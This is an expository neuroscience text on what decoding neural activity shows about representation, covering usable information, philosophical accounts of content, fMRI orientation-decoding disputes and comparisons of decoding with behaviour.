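An observer who records only A learns nothing about the tilt, because the stimulus is equally likely to tilt either way whether or not A fires, so I(S; A) = 0 bits. The same is true of B. But A and B together determine the tilt, so I(S; A, B) = 1 bit. The same arithmetic applies to de-Wit and colleagues' encrypted message, with one neuron here serving as the key to the other.

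Suppose three readers each receive the signals from both neurons. One is a logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its weighted total into a probability. With a and b equal to 1 when the neurons fire and 0 when they are silent, its total is w₁a + w₂b + w₀. In the two right-tilted cases the totals are w₁ + w₀ and w₂ + w₀. In the two left-tilted cases they are w₀ and w₁ + w₂ + w₀. Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2w₀, so no choice of weights can make the total higher, on average, for right tilts than for left ones. The best this reader can do is set every weight to zero, which gives each tilt a probability of one half on every trial and extracts 0 bits.

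Another reader detects mismatches, firing when exactly one of its inputs does. It extracts the full 1 bit.

A third reader is a neuron that fires if it receives at least one spike. If it stays silent, the stimulus certainly tilted left, and if it fires, a right tilt is twice as likely as a left one. This reader extracts about 0.31 bits. Like the logistic regression, it uses a weighted sum, but it has a threshold. A small difference between the experimenter's model of a reader and the real reader can therefore determine whether there appears to be any information to read.

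### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) turned this dependence on the reader into a general measure. It describes a reader by the set V of prediction rules the reader can apply. Each rule f takes in a signal x and assigns a probability, f[x](y), to each possible answer y. The rule's penalty is −log₂ f[x](y), where y is the correct answer. The penalty is zero if the rule gave that answer a probability of 1, 1 bit if it gave it one half, and about 3.3 bits if it gave it one tenth.

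The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any of its rules can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Here E is the average over all cases, and "inf" means the lowest value the rules reach or approach. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for a reader that receives no signal. Usable information is the improvement due to the signal:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

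In the two-neuron example, every reader has 1 bit of uncertainty without a signal. Logistic regression cannot reduce this uncertainty, so its usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The mismatch detector reduces it to 0, so its usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, which is therefore what a reader with no limits could extract. If the signal and the answer are independent, usable information is zero for any reader. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the reader always be able to ignore the signal. Unlike mutual information, usable information can be greater in one direction than in the other. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard. For a reader with limited computing time, the primes therefore carry far more usable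 information about the product than the product does about the primes.

Processing can increase usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for it. Suppose that a third neuron, C, fires when A and B mismatch. Mutual information with the stimulus stays at 1 bit after this step. But logistic regression can extract nothing from A and B and nearly everything from C, so the information usable by logistic regression rises from 0 to nearly 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a public key. The encrypted text determines the original, so someone with unlimited computing power could recover it, and both texts have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. A program that analyses ordinary language can predict almost nothing from the encrypted text and a good deal from the decrypted one. Unlike De-Wit and colleagues' eavesdropper,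 who lacked the information, this program has all of it in the encrypted text but no means of extracting it.

The visual system's job looks much like the second kind of decryption. Its successive stages could be useful without adding any information about the scene, by converting what the retina supplies into forms that later neurons can use.

The difficulty in measuring usable information is specifying what the reader can compute. Neuroscientists usually let a linear classifier stand in for a downstream area. Ivanova and colleagues note that the branches through which neurons receive their inputs often combine them nonlinearly, so a real neuron may extract more than a linear classifier does. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) adds that a linear classifier may also extract more than a neuron can, since a neuron connects to only a few of the cells that the classifier can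 weight. For V2, the specification should include exactly what a V2 neuron can compute from the V1 cells that project to it. Neuroscientists don't know enough about those connections to specify this, so in practice usable information measures what a reader chosen for convenience could extract.

Even the right set of rules would leave a gap between what a reader could extract and what it does extract. Baker and colleagues separate four properties that an internal state may have:

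| Property | A state that has it | A state that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Carries information | Heart rate, about excitement | Activity unrelated to the thing in question |
| The information is useful | A maze-running rat's record of where the food is | The same rat's record of the texture of the walls |
| The format is usable | Object category in a late visual area | Object category in the retina |
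| The system actually uses it | A signal that changes what later areas do | A clear and relevant signal that nothing responds to |

Decoding with a linear classifier tests whether neural activity carries information in a format the brain is presumed able to use, and the choice of task determines whether that information counts as useful. It does not test whether the brain uses the information. Cutting a neuron's outgoing fibres would stop other neurons from receiving its signals through them, but would change neither the mutual information nor the usable information. De-Wit and colleagues' term "potential information" therefore covers both, although a high value of usable information for a realistic decoder makes actual use more plausible.

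Baker and colleagues think that different research projects need different concepts of representation, and that not all of these require the system to use the state. A computer scientist comparing ways to compress images can safely call any function of the image a representation. But someone who says that a brain area represents faces usually wants to explain how the animal recognises them, and a state with no effects can't help explain that.

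### Function and misrepresentation

Most philosophers of mind want more than information and use, because a system can use a state that is wrong. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman whose glasses flip the image entering her eyes. At first she reaches to the left for things on her right. But the flip only exchanges one set of signals for another, so her visual activity shares as many bits with the scene as it did before. Similarly, a neuron that matches the stimulus on 10% of trials carries the same 0.53 bits as one that matches it on 90%. To say that the woman's brain has misrepresented the scene, we need a standard for what its states are supposed to stand for.

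Fred Dretske developed such a standard, starting in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) with a stricter definition of information than Shannon's. A signal carries the information that something is the case only if the signal, combined with what the receiver already knows, gives it a probability of 1. If a grating tilts right only 90% of the times a neuron fires, the firing does not carry the information that the grating tilts right. This definition rules out false information, so Dretske needed another way to explain error. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he explained it through function. An internal state represents a condition if its function is to indicate that condition, and learning can give it this function. Suppose a cell in a rat's brain fires when a tone sounds, and food always follows the tone. Training strengthens the cell's connection to the movements that take the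 rat to the food, because the cell indicates the tone. Indicating the tone then becomes the cell's function, so the cell misrepresents if it later fires in silence.

On Dretske's account, a state must affect a receiver and must have gained that effect *because* of what it indicates. A recording made after training doesn't show why a connection formed.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) starts from outcomes that a system achieves reliably and that evolution, learning or the organism's own survival has stabilised. On Shea's account, an internal state represents something if the state's relation to it explains how the system achieves those outcomes. He calls relations that can explain this *exploitable*. They are either correlations or structural correspondences. In a structural correspondence, relations among internal states mirror relations in the world, as distances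 on a street map mirror distances in a town.

A system can exploit a structural correspondence only if its processing is sensitive to the relation among the internal states. This is a principled version of de-Wit and colleagues' point about retinotopic maps. Downstream neurons do not respond to the distance between V1 cells, so on Shea's criterion the map's layout by itself represents nothing. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot, are a better candidate for an exploitable correspondence. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another, and the rat's brain could use those links to rehearse a route before the rat takes it.

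Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, drew on this literature for criteria that experimenters could apply. They use a case from animal behaviour to explain why correlation is not enough. Many animals flee when a dark shape looms over them. The neural activity that triggers the flight may correlate almost perfectly with a growing dark patch on the retina. But dark patches are harmless, and the flight makes sense as an escape from a predator. The activity correlates less well with predators, because a false alarm does the animal little harm, while a miss may kill it. An experimenter who assigned content by the strongest correlation would conclude that the activity represents the patch rather than the predator.

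Baker, Lansdell and Kording originally proposed four criteria. The neural activity should correspond to the thing represented, it should help to cause behaviour, the behaviour should fail without it, and there should be a purpose that determines when it counts as a misrepresentation. The third is hard to defend as a general rule, because a car with two speed sensors could hold its speed after either one failed, even though both might have been in use. *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022) reduced their list to correlation, causal role and purpose.

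Their causal criterion differs from that of de-Wit and colleagues, who look for an effect on the next brain area. A V1 signal that changed activity in V2 would meet de-Wit and colleagues' criterion even if it never influenced the animal's behaviour. But stimulating an area might change behaviour without revealing which feature of the area's activity was responsible. Evidence of both effects supports a claim of representation better than evidence of either alone.

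### Brette's case against neural codes

All these proposals assume that it makes sense to treat neural activity as a coded message. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Brette (2018) argued that it usually does not, and that a better account of the receiver would not change this.

He points out that a supposed code depends on details of the experiment that the neuron's activity does not carry. Suppose a V1 cell prefers right tilts and responds more strongly at high contrast. For right tilts, it fires 40 spikes a second at high contrast and 20 at low contrast. For left tilts, it fires 20 and 10. An experimenter who keeps the contrast fixed will find that the firing rate gives 1 bit of information about tilt. If all four stimuli are equally common and the contrast is unknown, a rate of 20 could come from either tilt, and the information falls to 0.5 bits.

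This warning is sound for claims based on single cells under controlled conditions, but it applies less to groups of cells. If a reader also received signals from a cell that responds most to left tilts, it could determine the tilt at either contrast from which of the two cells fired more.

Brette's deeper objection is that a code has meaning only for someone who already knows what its symbols refer to. The experimenter can match stimuli to responses, but the animal has only the responses, so it has to build up knowledge of its surroundings from how its sensations change as it moves. Brette therefore regards the data processing inequality, by which information cannot increase as it passes along a chain, as irrelevant to perception. In *Neural coding* (2019), a reply to his critics, he explains that by information he means knowledge that the organism constructs, much as scientists construct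 theories.

De-Wit and colleagues, who were among those critics, blamed two more assumptions in their 2019 reply, besides those about the receiver and the channel. Neuroscientists concentrate on decoding the parts of a stimulus, although perception depends on how the parts combine. They also assume *veridicality*, that perception recovers properties that exist in the world as the experimenter describes them. On this view, a researcher could drop all four assumptions and still use Shannon's mathematics to study how one brain area affects another.

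De-Wit and colleagues asked what the brain can decode from its own activity, and Brette objected that only the experimenter literally decodes anything. A decoder turns a signal back into the terms of the original message, such as degrees of tilt, and the brain never turns its spikes into degrees. If some part of the brain did, another part would have to read the result, and so on without end.

Brette is right about the word, but the requirement that a signal have a receiver does not depend on it. The heater in de-Wit and colleagues' thermostat responds to the current without working out the temperature, and its response makes the current useful. A V2 neuron can be a receiver in the same way, by firing or not firing, and no inner reader has to interpret what it does. Brette's point is a stronger objection to usable information as a description of the brain. The readers in Xu and colleagues'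 theory output a probability for each possible stimulus, but a V2 neuron outputs spikes, and the experimenter has to decide what those spikes would mean as a prediction about the stimulus.

Brette also objects to explanations in which one component causes the next to act. He thinks they fail even for a set of gears, where every part constrains the others, and brain areas are linked in loops too. De-Wit and colleagues' plan to trace "what causes what" from area to area is open to this criticism. The loops make it harder to say which area informs which, but an experimenter can still change the activity of one area and measure how soon, and in what way, another area's activity changes.

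## Studies that decode from brain activity alone

Most claims about neural representation come from studies in which researchers present stimuli, record the brain's response and train a classifier on the recordings, without changing the brain area. Two early fMRI studies made this approach popular. One decoded the kind of object a person was looking at, and the other, by Kamitani and Tong, decoded the orientation of gratings. Orientation is the better test case because physiologists already knew that V1 cells respond to it, so it should be easy to say what a classifier is detecting.

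### Faces, houses and shoes

In the late 1990s, imaging researchers usually asked which brain region responded most to a category of object. They had found that the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds more to faces than to other objects. *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) proposed that the weaker responses around such a region also carry information about what a person is seeing.

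They scanned six people who were looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures. Each person completed 12 runs, and each run contained one 24-second block per category. The researchers split the runs into odd and even ones and worked out the average pattern of voxel responses to each category in each half. To tell shoes from chairs, they compared two correlations:

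r(shoes on even runs, shoes on odd runs) and r(shoes on even runs, chairs on odd runs)

A comparison counted as correct if the correlation within the category was higher than the correlation between categories. This is about the simplest decoder possible, since it needs no trained weights. It was right in 96% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

More surprisingly, accuracy fell only to 94% when Haxby and colleagues removed, for each pair of categories, every voxel that responded most to either one. Ritchie and colleagues describe this as decoding faces without the fusiform face area, but Haxby and colleagues chose which voxels to remove by their responses in this experiment, not by a separate map of that area. Using only the voxels that responded most to faces, Haxby and colleagues identified categories with 83% accuracy and did better than chance for every category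 except shoes.

The patterns might have reflected brightness or contrast rather than the kind of object. To check, Haxby and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment with photographs and line drawings of faces, houses and chairs. They could identify the category of a drawing using patterns from the photographs, and vice versa, again with 96% accuracy, even after excluding the voxels that responded most to the categories being compared.

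Haxby and colleagues concluded that representations of faces and objects are spread widely over this cortex and overlap. Haxby later said, in a retrospective for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, that the discovery showed visual cortex has no patches that process only one category. But the data show only what the patterns distinguish. Every part of the region they examined distinguished among several categories, and the researchers acknowledged that they therefore could not explain how brain damage can leave someone unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise other objects. An obvious possibility is that some of the cortex that carries information about faces plays no part in recognising them. Haxby and colleagues raised another possibility, that such losses may never result from damage confined to one category's region.

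Pattern analysis may also fail to distinguish between theories of how the cortex is organised. Cowell and Cottrell, in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, trained a neural-network model on six categories of photographs and applied pattern analysis to its object-encoding layer. The results matched both those of Haxby and colleagues and those of a 2002 study by Mona Spiridon and Nancy Kanwisher that seemed to contradict Haxby's. If one system can produce both sets of results, neither set is enough by itself to identify the kind of system that produced it.

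### Eight orientations from coarse voxels

Kamitani and Tong also showed four people gratings at eight orientations, 22.5° apart. For each orientation, the decoder computed a weighted sum of the activity in 400 voxels, then chose the orientation with the highest sum. Its typical error (root mean square) was 17.9°, 21.0°, 22.2° and 31.2° for the four people, compared with 52.8° for guessing. Most of its wrong answers were neighbouring orientations, although its training didn't include which orientations were neighbours.

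Accuracy declined along the visual pathway. The average error was about 30° in V1 and V2, 40° in V3 and 46° in V4. In the motion area MT+ it was 53°, no better than guessing.

It is puzzling that orientation can be decoded from voxels. V1 cells that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns, which in monkeys are only 0.3 to 0.5 mm wide. Kamitani and Tong's voxels measured 3 mm on each side, so each one should have contained columns for every orientation and responded about equally to all gratings.

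Kamitani and Tong suggested that the mixture of orientation preferences in each voxel is slightly uneven. *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity* (2025) estimates that a 2.5 mm voxel contains around 25 columns. Suppose 13 of them prefer 45° and 12 prefer 135°, and each column responds with 2 to its preferred grating and 1 to the other. The voxel's total response is then 38 to the 45° grating and 37 to the 135° grating.

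A difference of less than 3% is useless in one voxel but not in hundreds. Let d be the difference between a voxel's average responses to the two gratings, measured in standard deviations of its trial-to-trial noise. If n voxels each have a difference of this size and their noise is independent, the best linear classifier is correct with probability

Φ(d√n / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.2, one voxel gets 54% of trials right and 200 voxels get 92%. Real voxels share some of their noise, so the gain is usually smaller. But the formula holds whatever causes the difference between the gratings, and neuroscientists have spent two decades arguing about the cause.

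### Columns, maps or edges

Kamitani and Tong supported the column explanation with a simulation. When they arranged simulated columns in a perfectly regular order, decoding from coarse voxels was poor. When they added small random variations, like those in real animals, accuracy came close to what they had found in people. This showed that uneven sampling of columns *could* explain the result.

The main rival explanation was a large-scale map. In parts of V1 that serve peripheral vision, voxels respond most to stripes that point towards the spot where the person is looking. For example, voxels that serve the area above that spot respond most to vertical stripes, and voxels that serve the area to its right respond most to horizontal ones. A classifier could use this *radial bias* without any signal from columns. Kamitani and Tong had tested for it by dividing the voxels into 16 groups by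 direction from the centre of gaze and giving each group the same average response on every trial. The decoder's error rose only from 22.7° to 26.7°, so they thought the bias contributed little.

Jeremy Freeman, David Heeger, Elisha Merriam and colleagues disagreed, and argued in 2011 that decoding depends on the map. In a later experiment, some of the same researchers shifted the scanner's slices by 1 mm, half a voxel, which changes the mixture of columns in each voxel but hardly affects a map that spans all of V1. Decoding was just as accurate. One of Kamitani and Tong's results also fits the map explanation. In two people, they trained the decoder on one day and tested it on scans from 31 or 40 days later, and the error grew by a degree or less. It is hard to put a head back in exactly the same position after a month, and the misalignment would affect a coarse map less than a sample of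 columns.

In *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, Arjen Alink, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues tested whether the map was necessary for decoding. They used pairs of gratings tilted equally to either side of vertical, and pairs of spirals tilted equally to either side of the radial direction. A preference for vertical or radial stripes favours neither member of such a pair, but the researchers could still decode which one a person was seeing. Four years later, in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, they reported that 2 mm voxels within one small patch of V1 had reliably opposite preferences. The two kinds of voxel were intermingled, and the researchers could decode orientation from either kind alone. A smooth map would give neighbouring voxels similar preferences, so it cannot fully explain the decoding.

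Thomas Carlson had already proposed in 2014 that the apparent map might come from the picture rather than the brain. Experimenters usually show gratings inside a round frame. If a cell responds to stripes of a certain width whatever their tilt, rotating a large grating doesn't change its response when its receptive field lies in the middle. When the receptive field lies on the border, the stripes stop partway across it. Mathematically, the cut-off pattern is a mixture of many widths and tilts, and the mixture depends on the angle at which the stripes meet the border. The cell's response therefore changes as the grating rotates, although the cell has no preferred orientation.

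Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, worked out this effect with a model of V1. They added up the model's responses over all its orientation filters, which should leave no preference for any tilt, but the totals still showed a radial bias when the grating had a round frame. The model also made the risky prediction that multiplying the grating by a set of rings should make voxels prefer radial stripes, while multiplying it by a set of wedges, like slices of a pie, should make the same voxels prefer stripes at right angles to those.

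Scans of 13 people confirmed this. A classifier trained on gratings with rings did well when tested on the same kind of grating, but did worse than chance on gratings with wedges, which means that it was systematically wrong. When the researchers shifted all the orientation labels for one set by 90°, accuracy returned almost to its earlier level. The classifier had learned how the stripes met the edges, not which way they tilted. Using voxels as small as 0.9 mm, which should strengthen any signal from columns, did not change the result. The model's predictions for single voxels were much less precise, correlating with the measured preferences at only 0.26 and 0.20. Roth and colleagues also acknowledge that other orientation signals may have been present but hidden.

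*Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (Roth, Kay and Merriam, 2022) suggests that V1 has a coarse orientation map of its own, though the map's effect on voxels is weak. The study used scans of eight people who had each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. The researchers fitted two models to every voxel. One predicted responses from the edges and stripe widths in the photographs, and the other also used orientation. Averaged over all voxels, both models explained about 3% of the variation in new data. But adding orientation improved the predictions for voxels with clear signals, and the voxels' preferred orientations formed a radial map. The map remained when the researchers first removed everything that the simpler model could explain.

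According to the paper's abstract, the study ends a long debate. At most, it settles whether fMRI can detect orientation preferences that do not come from edges. According to the paper's discussion, the dispute over columns and maps in decoding remains open, and the study does not address it directly. In *Framing orientation selectivity*, De Lange and Ekman (2018) had also described the debate as continuing.

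For gratings in a round frame and voxels of 2 or 3 mm, the evidence favours coarse signals as the main source of orientation decoding. The slice-shifting and ring-and-wedge experiments are the most persuasive because they tested how changing the supposed cause affected decoding. *Shared computational principles* likewise attributes most of the orientation signal in voxels to cells pooled without regard to orientation. Alink and colleagues' intermingled voxels are good evidence that finer signals also contribute, but nobody has established how much of that contribution comes from columns.

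More detailed scans may eventually show whether orientation decoding relies on columns. *Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth using BOLD- and CBV-fMRI* (2026) includes maps of columns in individual people, made with a 7-tesla scanner, but those columns differ in which eye drives them, not in orientation. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026) still presents pattern analysis as a way to recover information that columns hold below the scanner's resolution. In one of its two monkeys, a classifier identified gratings with 66.1% accuracy in V1, 59.4% in V4 and 63.8% in TEO, a later area that helps with recognising objects. The gratings filled the display, which leaves fewer edges in view, but the accuracies alone are not enough to tell what the classifier used in each area.

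### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues draw a general lesson from the orientation dispute. They think that many neuroscientists accept a principle which they call the *decoder's dictum*: if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the patterns represent it. Neuroscientists rarely argue for the principle, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind it:

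1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from the activity, the activity contains information about them.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, there must be some way to decode it from their activity.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a form the system can use.
4. Linear classifiers work much as the brain does when one neuron reads others, by adding up weighted inputs.
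5. So if a linear classifier can decode something, the activity probably represents it.

According to the second premise, information that the brain represents can be decoded. The conclusion is the converse, that information which can be decoded is represented in the brain. This does not follow from the premise, just as a rash does not show that someone has measles, even though measles causes a rash. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about linear classifiers, which is meant to guarantee that the brain can read whatever the classifier can.

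Kriegeskorte and Rogier Kievit, who defend decoding, state this premise in *Representational geometry* (2013): a region explicitly represents a property if the property can be read out with a linear combination of the region's neural activities. But their definition refers to neurons, whereas an fMRI classifier combines voxels, which no cell receives as input.

Everyone in the debate agrees that the dictum fails for powerful nonlinear classifiers, which could decode almost anything from the retina. Ritchie and colleagues argue that it also fails for linear classifiers, which they call "informationally greedy". Neurons could add up inputs as a linear classifier does, but that doesn't limit which differences the classifier uses. With 200 voxels, a difference between conditions of a fifth of a standard deviation in each voxel is enough for 92% accuracy, whether it comes from columns, a map or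 the frame around the picture.

They give two more reasons for suspicion. First, psychologists have known since the 1970s that linear models often predict well even with nearly arbitrary weights, so a classifier's success is little evidence that its weights resemble anything in the brain. Second, Tyler Davis and colleagues simulated an fMRI signal that had no genuine pattern across voxels. Averaging over the region missed the signal, but a classifier decoded it reliably, which shows that pattern analysis can succeed where there is no pattern.

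The argument is convincing as an attack on premise 4, but Ritchie and colleagues overstate it when they say that orientation decoding shows classifiers picking up information that the brain does not use. The dispute shows only that nobody knew which information the classifiers were using, and the brain may well use some of the candidates. Roth, Kay and Merriam point out that people are more sensitive to radial stripes than to others, and suggest that V1's radial map might be the reason. Responses to the edge of a grating could likewise help a person see where the grating ends. The classifier would then be reading a signal that the brain uses for something other than perceiving orientation.

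This is still enough to refute the dictum, which is about *what* the patterns represent. With edge effects, a classifier can identify orientation from cells that have no preferred orientation. Roth, Heeger and Merriam suspect that this has already happened with the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to V1. Another group decoded orientation from it and concluded that its cells are tuned to orientation, but the group had shown the gratings in a round frame, which could have produced edge effects.

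Ritchie and colleagues list six papers that state or imply the dictum, including a 2005 study by Chou Hung and colleagues. Hung and colleagues decoded objects from the activity of neurons in monkeys and described their method as a way to characterise the information a cortical area represents. The six papers are better evidence that researchers hold the dictum than the two opening sentences that de-Wit and colleagues quoted, because the six papers do infer representation from decoding.

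### Reverse inference

The dictum resembles *reverse inference*, an older way of reasoning from brain scans that Russell Poldrack criticised in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). In reverse inference, a researcher sees activity in a region and concludes that the person was using a particular mental process. Someone might argue, for example, that a task involves language because Broca's area became active during it.

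The conclusion is only as good as the region is selective. Poldrack used a database of published studies to estimate this for Broca's area. It was active in about 19% of comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that did not. Starting from even odds, activity there raises the probability that a task involved language to

0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08) ≈ 70%

which is some evidence, but not much.

Decoding largely avoids this problem. The researcher knows what each person saw, trains the classifier on that person's brain activity, and measures how well the patterns distinguish the conditions, without assuming what the region usually does. But the result applies only to the alternatives in the experiment. A decoder trained on two gratings will classify every scan as one grating or the other, even if the person is looking at a face.

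The two inferences also have different conclusions. In a reverse inference, the researcher infers an unknown mental process from the scan. In the dictum, the researcher already knows the stimulus and infers that the activity represents it. High accuracy resolves Poldrack's worry about selectivity but does not support the inference that the activity represents the stimulus. Ritchie and colleagues call the dictum a similar but more nuanced form of inference, and the nuance makes it easier to miss that the claim about representation needs its own evidence.

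### Motion in V1 and faces in the temporal lobe

Trusting only the region with the best decoding does not save the dictum, because researchers decode motion from fMRI better in V1 than in the motion area, V5/MT+. Most neurons in V5/MT+ respond selectively to the direction of movement, while fewer than half of V1's neurons are sensitive to motion, and V1 has no columns for direction. Ritchie and colleagues cite decoding accuracies of 86% in V1 and 65% in V5/MT+ from a 2009 study by Kiley Seymour and colleagues of how visual cortex codes colour, motion and their combinations. Seymour and colleagues declined to rank the two areas on these scores, since the areas might differ in their underlying organisation.

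Helena Wang and colleagues later found a likely reason for the mismatch. Voxels in V1, V2 and V3, unlike those in MT+, are biased towards certain directions of motion. The classifier was apparently using this bias, which has little to do with how many cells in an area respond to direction.

Failures to decode can be just as misleading. Julien Dubois, Archy de Berker and Doris Tsao (2015) compared fMRI with recordings from single neurons in the macaque's face patches, regions with many cells that respond to faces. They could decode which way a face was pointing from fMRI patterns, and the single-neuron recordings were consistent with this. But as mentioned earlier, they could not decode *whose* face it was from fMRI patterns in the patches nearest the front of the brain, even though individual neurons there did distinguish between faces. *Representational geometry* describes earlier recordings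 from the frontmost of these patches, in which the neurons' responses to an individual stayed nearly the same across viewpoints.

According to de-Wit and colleagues, the probable reason is that cells that prefer different faces are mixed evenly through the patch. Every voxel would then contain as many cells for one face as for another, so its total response would be the same for both.

Both mismatches have the same cause. fMRI decoding depends heavily on whether cells with similar preferences lie close together, because voxels differ only when they do. This arrangement doesn't matter to a neuron that receives signals from those cells, as de-Wit and colleagues argued about retinotopic maps. Comparing decoding accuracy between areas is therefore a poor way to find out which area makes more use of a feature.

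### Decoding from the whole mouse brain

Recording directly from neurons removes the problem of voxels but not the problem of signals that many areas carry. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience groups, reported recordings from 621,733 neurons in 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas. Each mouse saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre for a reward.

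Signals about the patch appeared briefly in the classical visual areas, then in midbrain and hindbrain regions that also carried information about the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread.

A little probability theory shows what such a result does to the evidence from any single area. Let *used* mean that an area helps to produce the choice. By Bayes' theorem,

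P(used | decodable) = P(decodable | used) × P(used) / P(decodable)

Decoding the choice from an area can raise the probability that the area is used by at most a factor of 1 / P(decodable), because P(decodable | used) cannot exceed 1. If researchers could decode the choice from 90% of areas, decoding it from one of them would raise that probability by at most a ninth. If they could decode the stimulus from only 10% of areas, decoding it from one of them could raise the corresponding probability up to tenfold. Decoding is therefore more informative about the stimulus in this task than about the choice.

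The widespread signals may still have a use. A mouse that turns a wheel also shifts its body and feels the wheel move, and many areas might use information about the movement, for instance to discount the sensations it causes. But an area that uses the signal in that way does not help the mouse to choose. Finding the choice almost everywhere therefore leaves open which areas the behaviour depends on, the same question that Haxby and colleagues faced in the temporal lobe.

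### What successful decoding establishes

Some defenders of decoding accept most of this. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (2019), Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas say that decoding can reveal whether a region contains particular information in a format the decoder can use. They add that one significant result does little to constrain theories, and that researchers should compare many models. They also stress that a decoder supports a weaker conclusion if it generalises only to new scans of the same pictures than if it generalises to new pictures or to pictures of another kind.

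Testing whether a classifier generalises to a different kind of stimulus can reveal what it has learned, which answers part of the objection. Haxby and colleagues' patterns carried over from photographs to drawings, which excludes explanations that depend on the details of photographs. The orientation classifier trained on rings failed when Roth and colleagues tested it on wedges. But neither test shows what other brain areas do with the activity.

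The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2021 that brain scans offer a partial view of how neural representations are organised on a large scale. Her argument applies to comparing how similar the patterns for different stimuli are, not to merely showing that a classifier can separate them. Ritchie and colleagues are also optimistic about such comparisons, provided that the structure of the patterns predicts behaviour through a psychological model.

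Decoding on its own is strong evidence that a region's activity depends on the condition the experimenter varied. Finding such a dependence can be important when nobody expected it. Mark Williams and colleagues (2008) showed people objects away from the centre of gaze and decoded the objects' shape from the part of V1 that serves the centre. No light from the objects fell on the corresponding part of the retina, so the signal probably came back from higher areas. The study supports this conclusion about the signal's route regardless of what the activity represents or which feature of it the classifier used.

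Several orientation results survive the dispute for the same reason. Kamitani and Tong also showed people two overlaid gratings and asked them to attend to one. Activity in early visual areas shifted towards the attended grating. The picture and its edges were the same whichever grating the person attended to, so only what the person was doing could account for the difference. Stephenie Harrison and Frank Tong (2009) asked people to remember a grating after it disappeared, and could decode its orientation from V1 for a prolonged period afterwards. No grating was on the screen during that time, so something in the brain must have kept V1's activity dependent on what the person had seen.

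## Studies that compare decoding with behaviour

Because a classifier's answers depend on the classifier, these studies also look at people's answers, which depend on what the brain does with its own signals. If the brain uses a pattern of activity to make a decision, changes in the pattern should affect the decision. People should make more mistakes when the pattern is weak and respond more slowly when it is ambiguous, and their judgements should be no more precise than the pattern allows. De-Wit and colleagues agree that a match between a signal and behaviour makes it more likely that the brain uses the signal, but they don't accept it as proof.

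Take an imaginary experiment in which a grating tilts left or right with equal probability. Two neurons each match the tilt on 90% of trials, and their mistakes are independent. The animal's choice always follows one of them, the "used" neuron, while the "unused" neuron affects nothing. A classifier scores 90% from either neuron, and each shares 0.53 bits with the tilt, so decoding cannot tell them apart. Sorting the trials by the animal's answer can:

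| | Used neuron | Unused neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the tilt on all trials | 90% | 90% |
| Matches the tilt when the animal is right | 100% | 90% |
| Matches the tilt when the animal is wrong | 0% | 90% |
| Matches the animal's choice | 100% | 82% |

The unused neuron still matches the choice on 82% of trials because the neuron and the choice both follow the tilt. A correlation with choices across all trials is therefore weak evidence that the brain uses the neuron. Comparing right and wrong trials is more informative.

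### Right and wrong answers about shape

Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher compared decoding with behaviour in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance* (2007). They scanned people who were judging which category an object's shape belonged to, and separated correct trials from incorrect ones. They then tried to decode the category from retinotopic cortex, which contains the early visual maps, and from the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), the shape-recognition region that is damaged in patient DF.

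The LOC and retinotopic cortex both carried information about the category. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein report that the category could be decoded from the LOC on correct trials but not on incorrect ones. Retinotopic cortex showed no such difference. Williams and colleagues concluded that the brain reads out the patterns in the LOC when it performs the task, and that the patterns in retinotopic cortex may be a by-product.

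Lapses of attention are a hard way to explain the result for the LOC. If people had made mistakes because they blinked or looked away, the patterns in retinotopic cortex should have weakened too. The result also fits DF's trouble with shapes.

The conclusion about retinotopic cortex is much weaker. If an early area carried the shape perfectly and all the mistakes arose later, a classifier would do equally well on right and wrong trials, even though every answer depended on that area. The same would be true of the retina, which people use to recognise shapes. Equal decoding on right and wrong trials therefore suggests that the mistakes arise elsewhere, but the brain may still use the area's signals.

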